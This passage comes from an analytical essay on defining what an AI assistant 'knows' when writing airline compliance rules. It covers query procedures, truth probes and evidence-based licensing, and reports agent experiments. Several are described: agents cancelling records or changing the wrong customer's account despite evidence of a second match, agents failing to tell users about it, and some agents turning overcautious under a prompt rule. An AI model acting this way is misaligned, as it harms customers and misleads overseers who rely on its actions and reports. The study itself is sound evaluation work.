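Both rules concern the local state in which the assistant acts. The assistant's data at that moment include the traveller's messages, the booking and any tool results. An auditor who opens a new conversation and asks about Chile runs the same algorithm on different data. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) studies this difference, and defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does when material accumulates in an initially empty context.

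Nobody would make this mistake under Rule 1, because a model with an empty context has no search result to read. The mistake is easy to make under Rule 2, because the model can answer the visa question without any context, even though the assistant's answer may have come from an old travel blog that the traveller pasted in.

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, put their questions in the acting context. They studied agents doing household tasks in simulated environments described in text. To find out what an agent believed at some moment, they added a question such as "Is the key currently in the box?" to the end of its whole history. They then compared the scores, called logits, that the network gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Because some questions attract a "yes" whatever comes before them, they subtracted the same comparison made with an empty history:

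belief score = [yes(h, q) − no(h, q)] − [yes(∅, q) − no(∅, q)]

Here q is the question, h is the history, ∅ is the empty history, and yes(h, q) is the score for "yes" after h and q. A positive result counts as leaning towards "yes".

This works for facts that an agent picks up during its task, such as where the key is, but it would fail for the visa requirement. If that requirement is in the parameters, the network favours "yes" even with an empty history, so the subtraction removes the knowledge that Rule 2 is about. A procedure designed for one of the airline's rules may therefore be useless for the other.

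In the formal definition, φ is a separate input and running the algorithm leaves d unchanged. A language model, however, reads the question as more text, so even a question asked in the right context changes that context. Software can put the question to a copy of the context and leave the original conversation unaffected. But suppose the traveller only wanted a cheap flight to Santiago. The question introduces the subject of visas to the copy, and X visa then holds in a state where the assistant had no reason to consider visas.

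The airline can avoid this difficulty by making the query part of the assistant. Before each booking, the software queries the model about whether the destination requires a visa, and it warns the traveller if the procedure returns "Yes". The assistant is then an algorithmic program containing the line "if X visa then warn", so by construction it satisfies Rule 2 with X in place of K. This seems to be the best form of the view, but it is still unclear how much one can infer from a "Yes".

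### Answers as evidence

Soundness is too strict a standard for most of what a model learned in training. A sound algorithm could never return "Yes" about a visa, because K visa is false whenever the web pages could be mistaken. Halpern and Pucella offer a weaker standard for algorithms that use randomness and sometimes err, and they treat each answer as evidence.

The first problem with randomness is that the same algorithm may return "Yes" on one occasion and "No" on the next, which leaves X without a definite truth value. Halpern and Pucella solve this by treating the outcomes of the coin tosses as a further input. For a language model, these would be the random draws that select each piece of text. An auditor who repeats a question makes new draws, so the result may differ from what the assistant would have got when it acted. But Halpern and Pucella's logic can also express the probability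 that the algorithm answers "Yes", which does not depend on any particular draw. The airline could therefore write Rule 2 as □(Pr(X visa) ≥ 0.9 → warn).

The weight of evidence that a "Yes" gives to φ is

w = P("Yes" | φ) / (P("Yes" | φ) + P("Yes" | ¬φ)).

In one of their examples, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. His algorithm tosses it once and returns "Yes, double-headed" if it lands heads. The probability of heads is 1 if the coin is double-headed and ½ if it is fair, so a "Yes" has weight 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. Similarly, if a query procedure returns "Yes" with probability 0.9 when a country requires a visa and 0.2 when it doesn't, a "Yes" has weight 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

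Converting this weight, w, into a probability requires a starting probability p, and the result is wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)). When nobody can supply p, Halpern and Pucella suggest asking how high it would have to be to reach a given level of certainty. For the airline to be at least 95% sure after this "Yes", p would have to be at least 0.81.

Unlike the probabilities of imagined training histories, the rates 0.9 and 0.2 can be measured by asking the question about many countries whose rules the tester knows. But the rates describe a class of questions, not Chile in particular. Bob's algorithm tosses the actual coin, so its answer depends on what the coin is like. A model with fixed parameters and a fixed context, however, has the same probability of answering "yes" whether or not Chile requires a visa today. Its answer is evidence only if Chile is typical of the class the tester tried.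 The airline therefore has to choose a class of questions instead of a system of runs.

### Why asking again may not help

Three independent "Yes" answers would have weight 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.729/0.737, or about 0.99. Repetition does work like this for some algorithms. Halpern and Pucella discuss a test for prime numbers that uses a randomly picked number to try to show that the candidate is composite. A prime always passes. For every composite number, at least half of the possible picks show that it is composite, so its chance of passing 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

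The word "every" matters there because, for a language model, the 0.2 is an average over countries. The model might answer "yes" a fifth of the time about each country that requires no visa, or it might always answer "yes" about a fifth of those countries and never about the others. In the second case, if the model is equally consistent about the countries that do require a visa, three "yes" answers are as likely as one, and the weight stays at 0.82.

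A mixture is more realistic. Suppose the model is wrong every time about one in ten of the countries that require no visa, and answers "yes" about each of the others with probability 1/9, which again gives 0.2 on average. If it still gives the same answer every time about each country that requires a visa, three "yes" answers have a weight of just under 0.90, and further samples cannot raise it above 0.90.

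Experiments suggest that such persistent errors are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each question and found errors that every sample repeated. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with and without written reasoning before the answer. Two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first, in all ten comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of 265,000 samples, describes agreement as a positive but weak signal of correctness.

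A single persistent error can make Halpern and Pucella's guarantee uninformative. They call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for φ if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α in every state where φ is true, and at most β in every state where φ is false. Unless the agent already knows that φ is false, a "Yes" then has weight at least α/(α + β). If each country counts as a state, β rises to 1 when there is even one country where φ is false and the model always answers "Yes". With α = 0.9, the guaranteed weight falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, which is less than the 0.5 of an answer unrelated to the facts, even if the model is accurate on average.

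Asking a different model would be a better second check. In Tan and colleagues' study, one model repeated the same error every time on some questions, and a larger model from another developer did the same on only 9.6% of them. But agreement between two models is evidence about Chile, while Rule 2 depends on what this assistant knows. The second model's answer could make a warning more accurate without showing that the assistant had a duty to give one.

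### Which errors matter for which rule

With X in place of K, Rule 1 becomes □(cancel → X unique) and Rule 2 becomes □(X visa → warn). If the algorithm is sound, X φ implies K φ, so the new Rule 1 is at least as strict as the old one and the new Rule 2 is at most as strict. Under the new Rule 2, the assistant no longer has to warn when it knows about the visa but the algorithm fails to return "Yes".

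Which error is dangerous therefore depends on the rule. Under Rule 1, a false "Yes" lets the assistant cancel a booking when two reservations fit the request, while a missed "Yes" only makes it ask the customer an unnecessary question. Under Rule 2, a missed "Yes" is worse than the unnecessary warning a false "Yes" produces. It hides a breach, because the traveller gets no warning and the record indicates that the assistant had nothing to warn about.

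A developer that trains a model to say more often that it is unsure therefore makes Rule 1 stricter and Rule 2 laxer. If the developer is responsible for breaches of Rule 2, it has a reason to prefer a model that claims not to know.

One procedure is therefore unlikely to suit both rules. With the earlier rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and on the generous assumption that three samples are independent, requiring all three to be "Yes" cuts false positives from 20% to 0.8% but finds only 73% of the facts. Accepting a single "Yes" out of three finds 99.9% of the facts but raises false positives to 49%. Rule 1 needs something like the stricter version, and Rule 2 something closer to the lenient one. The test in *Task Matters*, which credits a model with a fact only if every variation of the prompt gives the same answer, suits permissions well. If it were used for duties, it would excuse an assistant whenever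 one badly worded prompt changed the answer.

### Knowledge that is easy to reach

Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to finish within one step of the run, but let the designer decide how long a step is. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, regards the lack of a firm time limit as the most important gap in such models. For example, a baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land doesn't know where it will land. Soysal starts from philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea that knowing whether something is so means being able to make one's actions depend on whether it is so. On this account, an agent knows φ if its algorithm returns "Yes" within a short time ε and φ is true.

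In Soysal's example, Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can use this to order the right amount of equipment, but she may not know whether 6,299 is prime, so she cannot act on whether it is. To allow for such cases, Soysal adds impossible worlds, in which a prime number may be composite. On this account, an agent still knows what is true in every world it cannot rule out, but it need not be logically omniscient.

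For a language model, the time limit is a limit on how much text it may write before it answers. The same model may get the visa question wrong if it answers immediately, but get it right if it first writes a page of working. Rule 2 therefore has to state a limit, and a sensible one would be the time a traveller is prepared to wait. Soysal lets ε vary with the context in which people attribute knowledge. That is reasonable for everyday talk, but the airline and its auditor would have to agree on a figure beforehand.

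Requiring only that the answer be true avoids the problem of mistaken web pages, since no other run has to be considered, but a lucky guess would then count as knowledge. Soysal accepts that knowledge plausibly takes more than true belief, and mentions the further condition that the algorithm be right in nearby possible worlds. Someone would then have to decide whether a world in which Chile dropped its visa requirement in July is nearby, which is much the same as choosing R.

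The link between knowledge and action causes more trouble for the query view. In Soysal's model, an agent that can easily compute a fact can thereby act on it. But language models sometimes answer a question correctly and then act as if they had not, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives a formal test of whether a stated belief could have produced the observed actions. The opposite also happens, at least in people. Soysal, who criticises earlier algorithmic models for being too linguistic, cites Stalnaker's shrewd but inarticulate chess player, who can use information to choose a move but not to answer a question. An assistant might likewise fill in the visa section of a booking form correctly and still give the wrong answer when asked about the visa. Soysal's remedy is to count any suitable behaviour as a "Yes", but an auditor would then need to know which behaviour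 to look for.

When a query procedure fails to return "Yes", the replies alone may not show whether the fact is missing from the parameters or the question failed to bring it out. ChatGPT's compliance with Rule 2 in Pollard's case would depend on which is true.

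## The view that knowledge must be found in internal representations

An auditor who takes this view would settle Pollard's case by looking inside the network. A model's answers are behaviour, which depends on more than what the model knows. A model that says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the opposite if asked to play Aristotle, but this doesn't show that it has forgotten the fact. Misleading context can have a similar effect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80% to 71%.

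If answers can change while knowledge stays the same, knowledge cannot be a pattern of answers. On this view, the assistant knows about the visa only if some state inside it plays the role that a belief plays in a person. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such theories representationalist and contrasts them with dispositionalist theories, which define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour.

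In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters and used a probe to score false statements that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous ether transmits light. The scores were scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on sample answers in character made it play the characters convincingly but raised the score of these falsehoods by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged the claims, the model stood by them 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. The probe therefore reveals a difference that fluent acting hides. But the researchers' challenge was also just a question, and it revealed the difference too, so someone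 who prefers queries could reply that the auditor only needs to ask better ones.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use no internal evidence. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, a degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. If one number explains so much behaviour, an auditor may not need to examine the network's internal representations. However, the prompts were not designed to make the models misstate their beliefs, which is the case that worries people who want to examine those representations.

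Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for looking for knowledge in internal representations. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether a model cares about winning. But researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models had few ways of acting on the world, which is much less true of an assistant that cancels bookings.

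### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to work out its output. They propose four conditions for such a tag: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A tag can meet each condition to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the tag to be right about most of what the model should have got right. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, so if the tag were often wrong and the model still performed well, something else would have to explain its performance. A tag in the airline's assistant that marked "Santiago is in Chile" as false half the time would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training texts, but decided that reasonableness is too hard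 to test. The airline would therefore have to leave recently changed visa rules out of its test, since a model trained on older texts would get them wrong even if the tag worked properly.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a tag marks truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of test statements. A tag for claims that many websites repeat might pass the test but keep marking "Chile requires a visa" as true for years after Chile dropped the requirement.

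Coherence requires the tag to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Australians need a visa for Chile" as true, it should mark the negation as false and the paraphrase "Chile requires visas of Australians" as true. It should also work for combined sentences, such as "Chile requires a visa and Peru does not". If an assistant's tag marked both "Australians need a visa" and "Australians can enter without a visa" as true, it would violate this condition, and nobody could say what the assistant's view was. Neither people nor models can be expected to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence and suggests treating coherence as a matter of degree.

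Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the tag work across subjects. It would fail if a probe correctly read the assistant's beliefs about the locations of cities but read its beliefs about visas backwards. The condition helps interpreters read beliefs on subjects where the right answer is unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. The airline's two rules make uniformity hard to achieve. The visa requirement is a fact about the world that the model learned in training, while the number of matching reservations is a fact about one search result, so a probe that reads one might not read the other.

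The use condition requires the tag to influence the output in the way a belief would. If the tag for Chile's visa requirement is correct but the assistant's reply depends only on what the traveller seems to want to hear, the assistant doesn't meet the condition. Use is hard to test because the effects of a belief depend on the agent's aims. An honest assistant that knows about the visa will warn the traveller, while one trying to sell a ticket could use the same knowledge to keep the conversation away from visas.

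*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the conditions to representations of emotion. It finds strong evidence of use and partial support for coherence, but no counterpart to accuracy, because there is no fact for an emotion to be right about. Accuracy therefore distinguishes candidates for belief from other representations. But a tag can meet all four conditions and still be wrong about Chile, so knowledge requires at least that the tagged statement also be true.

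### Tacit knowledge

If an auditor's question differs from the traveller's, it is unclear whether answering both draws on the same knowledge. The philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge suggests a way to decide. Budding (2025) applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A booking system with a table of visa rules has explicit knowledge, because it retrieves an entry that an engineer can also read. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about ear shape and to one about pupil shape, so we can't tell from its conformity which rule guides it. In a system with tacit knowledge, nobody can simply read off the rule, but a single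 internal structure, which Davies calls a causal common factor, produces all the outputs that fit it.

Suppose the airline's assistant says "yes" when a traveller asks whether they need a visa for Chile, lists a visa among the documents needed for Santiago, and fills in the visa section of a booking form correctly. If a single internal structure produces all three outputs, the assistant has tacit knowledge of the requirement. If training has left it with a separate association for each situation, it only conforms to the requirement. The outputs may be identical in both cases, but altering the internal structure can distinguish them. Altering a shared structure changes every output that depends on it, whereas altering a separate association changes only one.

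Davies also required that inputs with related meanings share some property that causes the same mechanism to process them. He thought networks with distributed representations could not meet this requirement, because they represent a word such as "coffee" differently in each context. Budding proposes a weaker requirement, under which similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing. Language models represent similar inputs by similar lists of numbers.

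The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the edit had reached a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such edits seem to work in only one direction, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called ..." did not bring up the Eiffel Tower. The edit may therefore have changed something narrower than the proposition that the tower is in Rome. The example also shows that tacit "knowledge" can be false, so in this respect it is no closer to K than belief is.

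### How a linear probe works

Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active from beliefs that a system holds without using them, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the inactive beliefs would be in the weights, and the active ones would be in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. Because probes read activations, an auditor who wants to find out what the weights hold about Chile has to run a sentence about Chile through the model and probe the resulting activations. Like a query, this requires giving the model an input, but it does not rely on the model's reply.

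Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for LLaMA-2, a model family now several generations old. Their simplest method has four steps.

1. Collect simple statements whose truth is not in doubt, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and an equal number of false ones.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer of the network, at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. Each statement yields a vector x, a list of thousands of numbers.
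3. Subtract the overall average from every vector. Then average the vectors of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false statements (μ⁻), and take the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is a direction that points from "false" to "true".
4. For a new statement, calculate p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, −0.5) for false ones. Then θ = (2, 1). If "Australians need a visa for Chile" produced the vector (0.8, 0.2), θ·x would be 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 and the probe would return about 0.86. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* treats such figures, even after calibration, as estimates of how well the model's representations support a statement, which may differ from the model's own degree of belief.

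Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts θ to separate the true statements from the false ones as well as possible. Both methods learn from labels that people supply, so they may pick up what people believe instead of what the model believes. To get around this, Burns and colleagues proposed a probe in 2022 that uses no labels, only the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

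They turned each question into two texts, one that answers it "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers it "No" (x⁻). To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No". They then chose the probe that made the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

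The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. To answer a question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and counted a result on one side of 0.5 as "Yes". The constraint does not determine which side means "Yes", so they evaluated the probe with whichever labelling was more accurate. The misleading questions lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy but not the probe's.

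The constraint is much too weak. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. For example, let h be 1 if a country's name begins with C and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero, but it classifies Chile and Canada as requiring visas and Peru as not requiring one.

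The feature the method finds depends on what stands out in the activations. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a line to film reviews stating whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. If an airline trained a probe on conversations in which travellers say whether they think they need a visa, the probe could learn to detect the travellers' opinions.

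### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the activations carry information about what is true. The model may not use that information, just as Moses's lamp switch does not use its information about the lamp. A sufficiently elaborate probe could factor a number in the cash machine's memory, and we might then credit the machine with a calculation that the probe had done. This is a good reason to keep probes as simple as a weighted sum.

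Chalmers finds the same division in philosophical theories of what mental states represent. In some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, while in others, what it represents depends on what it leads the system to do. K requires only that a state carry information, whereas someone who insists on an internal representation that functions as a belief also requires the state to affect what the system does.

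The usual reply to the objection is to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could read the colour of the piece on each square. When researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

Marks and Tegmark did something similar with truth. They prompted LLaMA-2 to label statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. While the model processed a false statement, they added a probe's direction to its activations and measured how far the label shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones. They trained two probes on sentences about cities. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction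 from the difference of averages scored 0.77, and the one from logistic regression scored only 0.13. Yet the two probes were about equally good at telling true statements from false ones, so a probe can be accurate even when the model hardly relies on its direction.

Interventions can show that a direction affects a model's output, but not that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction based on how likely a text's last word was, not on whether the text was true, and it scored 0.70. They suggest this happened because true translations also tend to be probable text. The case for use therefore has to rest on accuracy and coherence as well, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein want the conditions applied together. Changing a "true" or "false" label is also very different from changing what an agent does with a booking.

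### What the airline's rules would look like

Write T φ for "the model's internal tag marks φ as true". To give this a definite meaning, the airline could copy the assistant's current context, add a sentence that states φ, and record the activations at an agreed layer and position. T φ holds if the probe returns at least 0.9. Beforehand, tests on the same model would have to show that the tag meets the four conditions to an agreed degree. With knowledge understood as a true tagged statement, the rules become:

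- **Rule 1:** □(cancel → (T unique ∧ unique))
- **Rule 2:** □((T visa ∧ visa) → warn)

Here ∧ means "and". Rule 2 benefits most from the change, because the test of knowledge no longer depends on the reply to the traveller. ChatGPT would have broken the new version if T visa held while it told Pollard that he needed no visa. An auditor can decide this without imagining alternative training histories, and can look up whether Chile required a visa at the time.

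The tag adds little to Rule 1, because the new rule includes the plain version, which is already enough if the assistant's actions are conscious. A monitor that enforced only the part about the tag would be dangerous, because it would let an assistant cancel after misreading an ambiguous search result as a single match.

The airline must also decide whether inactive beliefs count. Adding a sentence about visas to the copied context reveals what the weights store about them, even if the subject had not come up. Reading the original conversation's activations alone would limit the duty to cases in which the belief was already active. This second option is closer to what Chalmers calls thought logging, a record of all the relevant beliefs and goals of an AI system over time. Chalmers regards thought logging as a long-term project because ordinary probes read only statements that someone has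 chosen in advance. That limitation matters less to an airline, which already knows to test for statements about visas.

Any such definition applies to one version of one model. Sturgeon and colleagues found that training a model on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave much more widely, also rotated its truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. The airline would therefore have to recheck the probe after each update, and perhaps train a new one. If it rents the model from a developer that does not share activations, it cannot do either and must rely on the developer's account of what the assistant knew.

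## The view that requirements should refer to recorded evidence

An airline that rents its model may never see the model's activations, but it can log every search the assistant makes, every tool result and every message from the traveller. People who take this view would write the rules in terms of that log. Rule 1 would become "cancel only if the log contains a complete search that returned exactly one reservation". A short program can check this, and the airline can keep both the rule and the program when it changes models.

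The assistant's reasons no longer matter. If a complete search returned one reservation, the assistant may cancel it, even if it misread the result and was right by luck. If the search returned two, cancelling without asking breaks the rule, however sure the assistant was.

### Does the word "knows" mislead?

Some people also want to keep "knows" out of the rules because the word encourages us to expect too much of language models. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, raised this concern about the word in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that when someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text. He accepted "knows" as a convenient shorthand, but worried that people would take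 it literally. He also thought that a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world, which a bare language model cannot do.

That last point has less force against an assistant that searches a booking system and changes its plan when it finds two reservations. Shanahan himself distinguished the bare model from the larger system around it. In a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he rejected the reductionist reading of his paper, according to which a model is only a next-word predictor. He explained that he was concerned with how people use words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, and not with metaphysics.

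The argument is a reason to avoid the everyday word "know" in a rule, but it doesn't apply to K, which has a stipulated meaning that even a lamp switch can satisfy. It also doesn't show what the airline should write instead.

### When an action is licensed

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for this that starts from presuppositions, the claims that a request takes for granted. For example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. Listeners usually accept a presupposition unless somebody objects, and a tool result can serve as the objection. The standard also covers claims the user states outright, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty."

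Let S be the set of possible states of the environment, such as all the possible contents of the booking system. The agent's evidence, σ, is the set of states in S that could have produced what the agent has observed. A claim φ is the set of states in which it is true. The evidence shows that φ is true if σ ⊆ φ, refutes φ if σ and φ have no state in common, and otherwise does neither.

An action is licensed if every claim it rests on meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

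- **Settled:** σ ⊆ φ. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user either decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

The standard is more lenient than Rule 1, and the airline should welcome that. If Sophia Silva has two reservations and tells the assistant which one to cancel, both still fit her original request, so a literal reading of Rule 1 forbids the assistant to cancel either. Under the standard, the assistant may cancel the one she chose.

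### "Settled" is K with a smaller local state

The first condition is the knowledge operator again. Write o(r, t) for everything the agent has observed by time t in run r, and s(r, t) for the state of the environment at that point. Suppose the agent's local state consists only of its observations, so that ℓ(r, t) = o(r, t). Its evidence at (r, t) is then

σ = { s(r′, t′) : o(r′, t′) = o(r, t) }.

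So σ ⊆ φ means that φ is true at every point of the system where the agent has made the same observations. Since the agent's observations are its whole local state, this is the definition of K φ.

A language model's local state contains its parameters as well as its observations. Extra information can only rule out points, so the model knows, in the sense of K, everything that its observations settle, and it may know more. People who want rules about evidence therefore keep K but apply it only to the part of the local state that engineers can read, which is how it already applied to the cash machine.

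The designer still has to choose the system of runs, because a single search result is inconclusive if the tool sometimes drops records without warning. But in this case the engineers can check their assumptions against the tool's code.

An agent usually cannot read a tool's code, only its description. In one condition that Zhao and colleagues tested, the tool returned only the first match, but its description was like that of a tool that returns every match. An agent that trusted the description had good reason to think that only one record fitted, but the result left that claim open. Zhao and colleagues regard this case as a test of the interface more than of the agent.

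### What no agent can do

Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether a database contains one matching reservation or two, because everything it is allowed to read is the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues call two worlds observationally equivalent if the user's instruction is the same in both and, whatever has happened so far, every permitted lookup has the same probability of returning each result in both. They prove that any agent is then equally likely in both worlds to act before it asks its first question.

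The proof is by induction. The agent chooses its first move from the instruction alone, so each move has the same probability in both worlds. If it makes a lookup, each possible result also has the same probability in both. Every transcript therefore has the same probability in both worlds after one step and, by the same reasoning, after each later step.

If the two worlds are only similar, the agent's probabilities of acting in them differ by at most the total variation distance between their transcript distributions. This distance is the most that the probability of any set of transcripts can differ between the two worlds. If it is 0.05, an agent that acts 98% of the time when one reservation fits will act at least 93% of the time when two do.

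The result resembles the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, but sampling poses no problem for it because it concerns probabilities. If an agent never cancels a reservation without being asked when there are two, it can never do so when there is one.

A second result is that any added safeguard, such as a line in the prompt or a program that vets each action, makes the agent act less often by the same amount in two equivalent worlds. This holds even if the safeguard requires more of the lookups that the agent could already make. Only a new kind of lookup helps, so the airline would have to change the tool.

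### One matching record or two

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents built on models from many vendors and, separately, three of the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026. They wrote 16 task templates across 14 domains, each with an instruction that names a record. The agent had a search tool, a tool for opening records and one irreversible action, and its prompt stated only its role. They varied what the search returned. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent took the action without first getting an answer from the user.

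| What the search returns | "One record fits" is | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | settled | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First of two matches, no warning | open | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | open | 79 (35 agents) | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | open | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
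| First of two, with a count of two | refuted | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | refuted | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the models had no warning of a second record, they all acted about as often as when there was only one, as expected from the bound. The newest models are much more careful than the earlier ones, but only when the tool's output or description gives them a reason to be.

A count of two refutes the claim as conclusively as a list of both records, yet the earlier agents acted far more often when they saw only the count. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted when one record matched, the rate of acting was 65% with the count and 24% with the list.

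The agents had not overlooked the count. When the experimenters asked in separate runs how many records fitted, most agents could answer correctly that there were two, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of the runs. Llama 4 Maverick gave the right number every time and also acted every time. Several other models mentioned the count in their written reasoning and then went ahead. Under a query procedure, these agents would count as knowing that two records fitted. An auditor with the log doesn't need to establish what they knew, because a count of two followed by a cancellation, without a question to the user in between, is already a breach.

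The agents could have opened the second record with one more search. Earlier agents acted in 72 of the 855 runs in which they opened it and in 1,496 of the 2,025 in which they did not. Since the agents chose whether to open it, some of this difference may reflect caution that would have stopped them anyway. But when the experimenters raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. At high effort, it still acted almost every time when only one record matched.

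In a second family of tasks, the user made a claim about the record to be changed, for example that a folder was empty when it held one item. A count worked as well as a list in these tasks. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted on true claims acted on false ones in 28% of runs with a count and 29% with a list. But in the first family, when the user added "There is only one", which the count contradicted, the agents acted more often, with the rate rising from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check what a user says about the record in hand but take the user's word about any other record they cannot see.

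### A line in the prompt, and a way to undo

One line in the prompt was an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorised and, if the description fitted more than one record, to report this and ask. Across the 36 earlier agents, this line reduced the rate of acting on a count of two from 54% to 9%.

Much of this came from agents asking more often in general, rather than from recognizing when they needed to ask. With the line in place, seven agents acted when there was one record and held back when there were two. Another 16 became so cautious that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match. When the tool returned only the first match with no warning, no agent's rates for one and two records differed by more than 9 points with the line in place.

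Agents often failed to meet the disclosure condition. The experimenters told 13 earlier agents that the action could be undone and gave them a tool for undoing it. Agents that had previously held back then acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An airline that relies on disclosure should have its software send the notice.

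### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues used τ-bench, a standard benchmark in which agents serve the customers of an online shop, to test what harm a poor lookup does in a more realistic setting. One of the benchmark's tools finds a customer by name and postal code and returns the first match. No two customers in the released data share both, so the flaw has no effect there. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postal code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents.

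When the lookup returned the wrong customer, the agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations (11 of 40 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7 of 40 for GPT-6.1 sol), mostly without ever questioning whose account it was. The experimenters then compared other lookups, using a simulated customer who could give their street address if asked. The results are percentages of conversations with the earlier agents, averaged where relevant over which customer came first in the database.

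| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Returns every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Returns every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Returns nothing until the street matches | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |
| (No second customer) | – | – | 66.0 |

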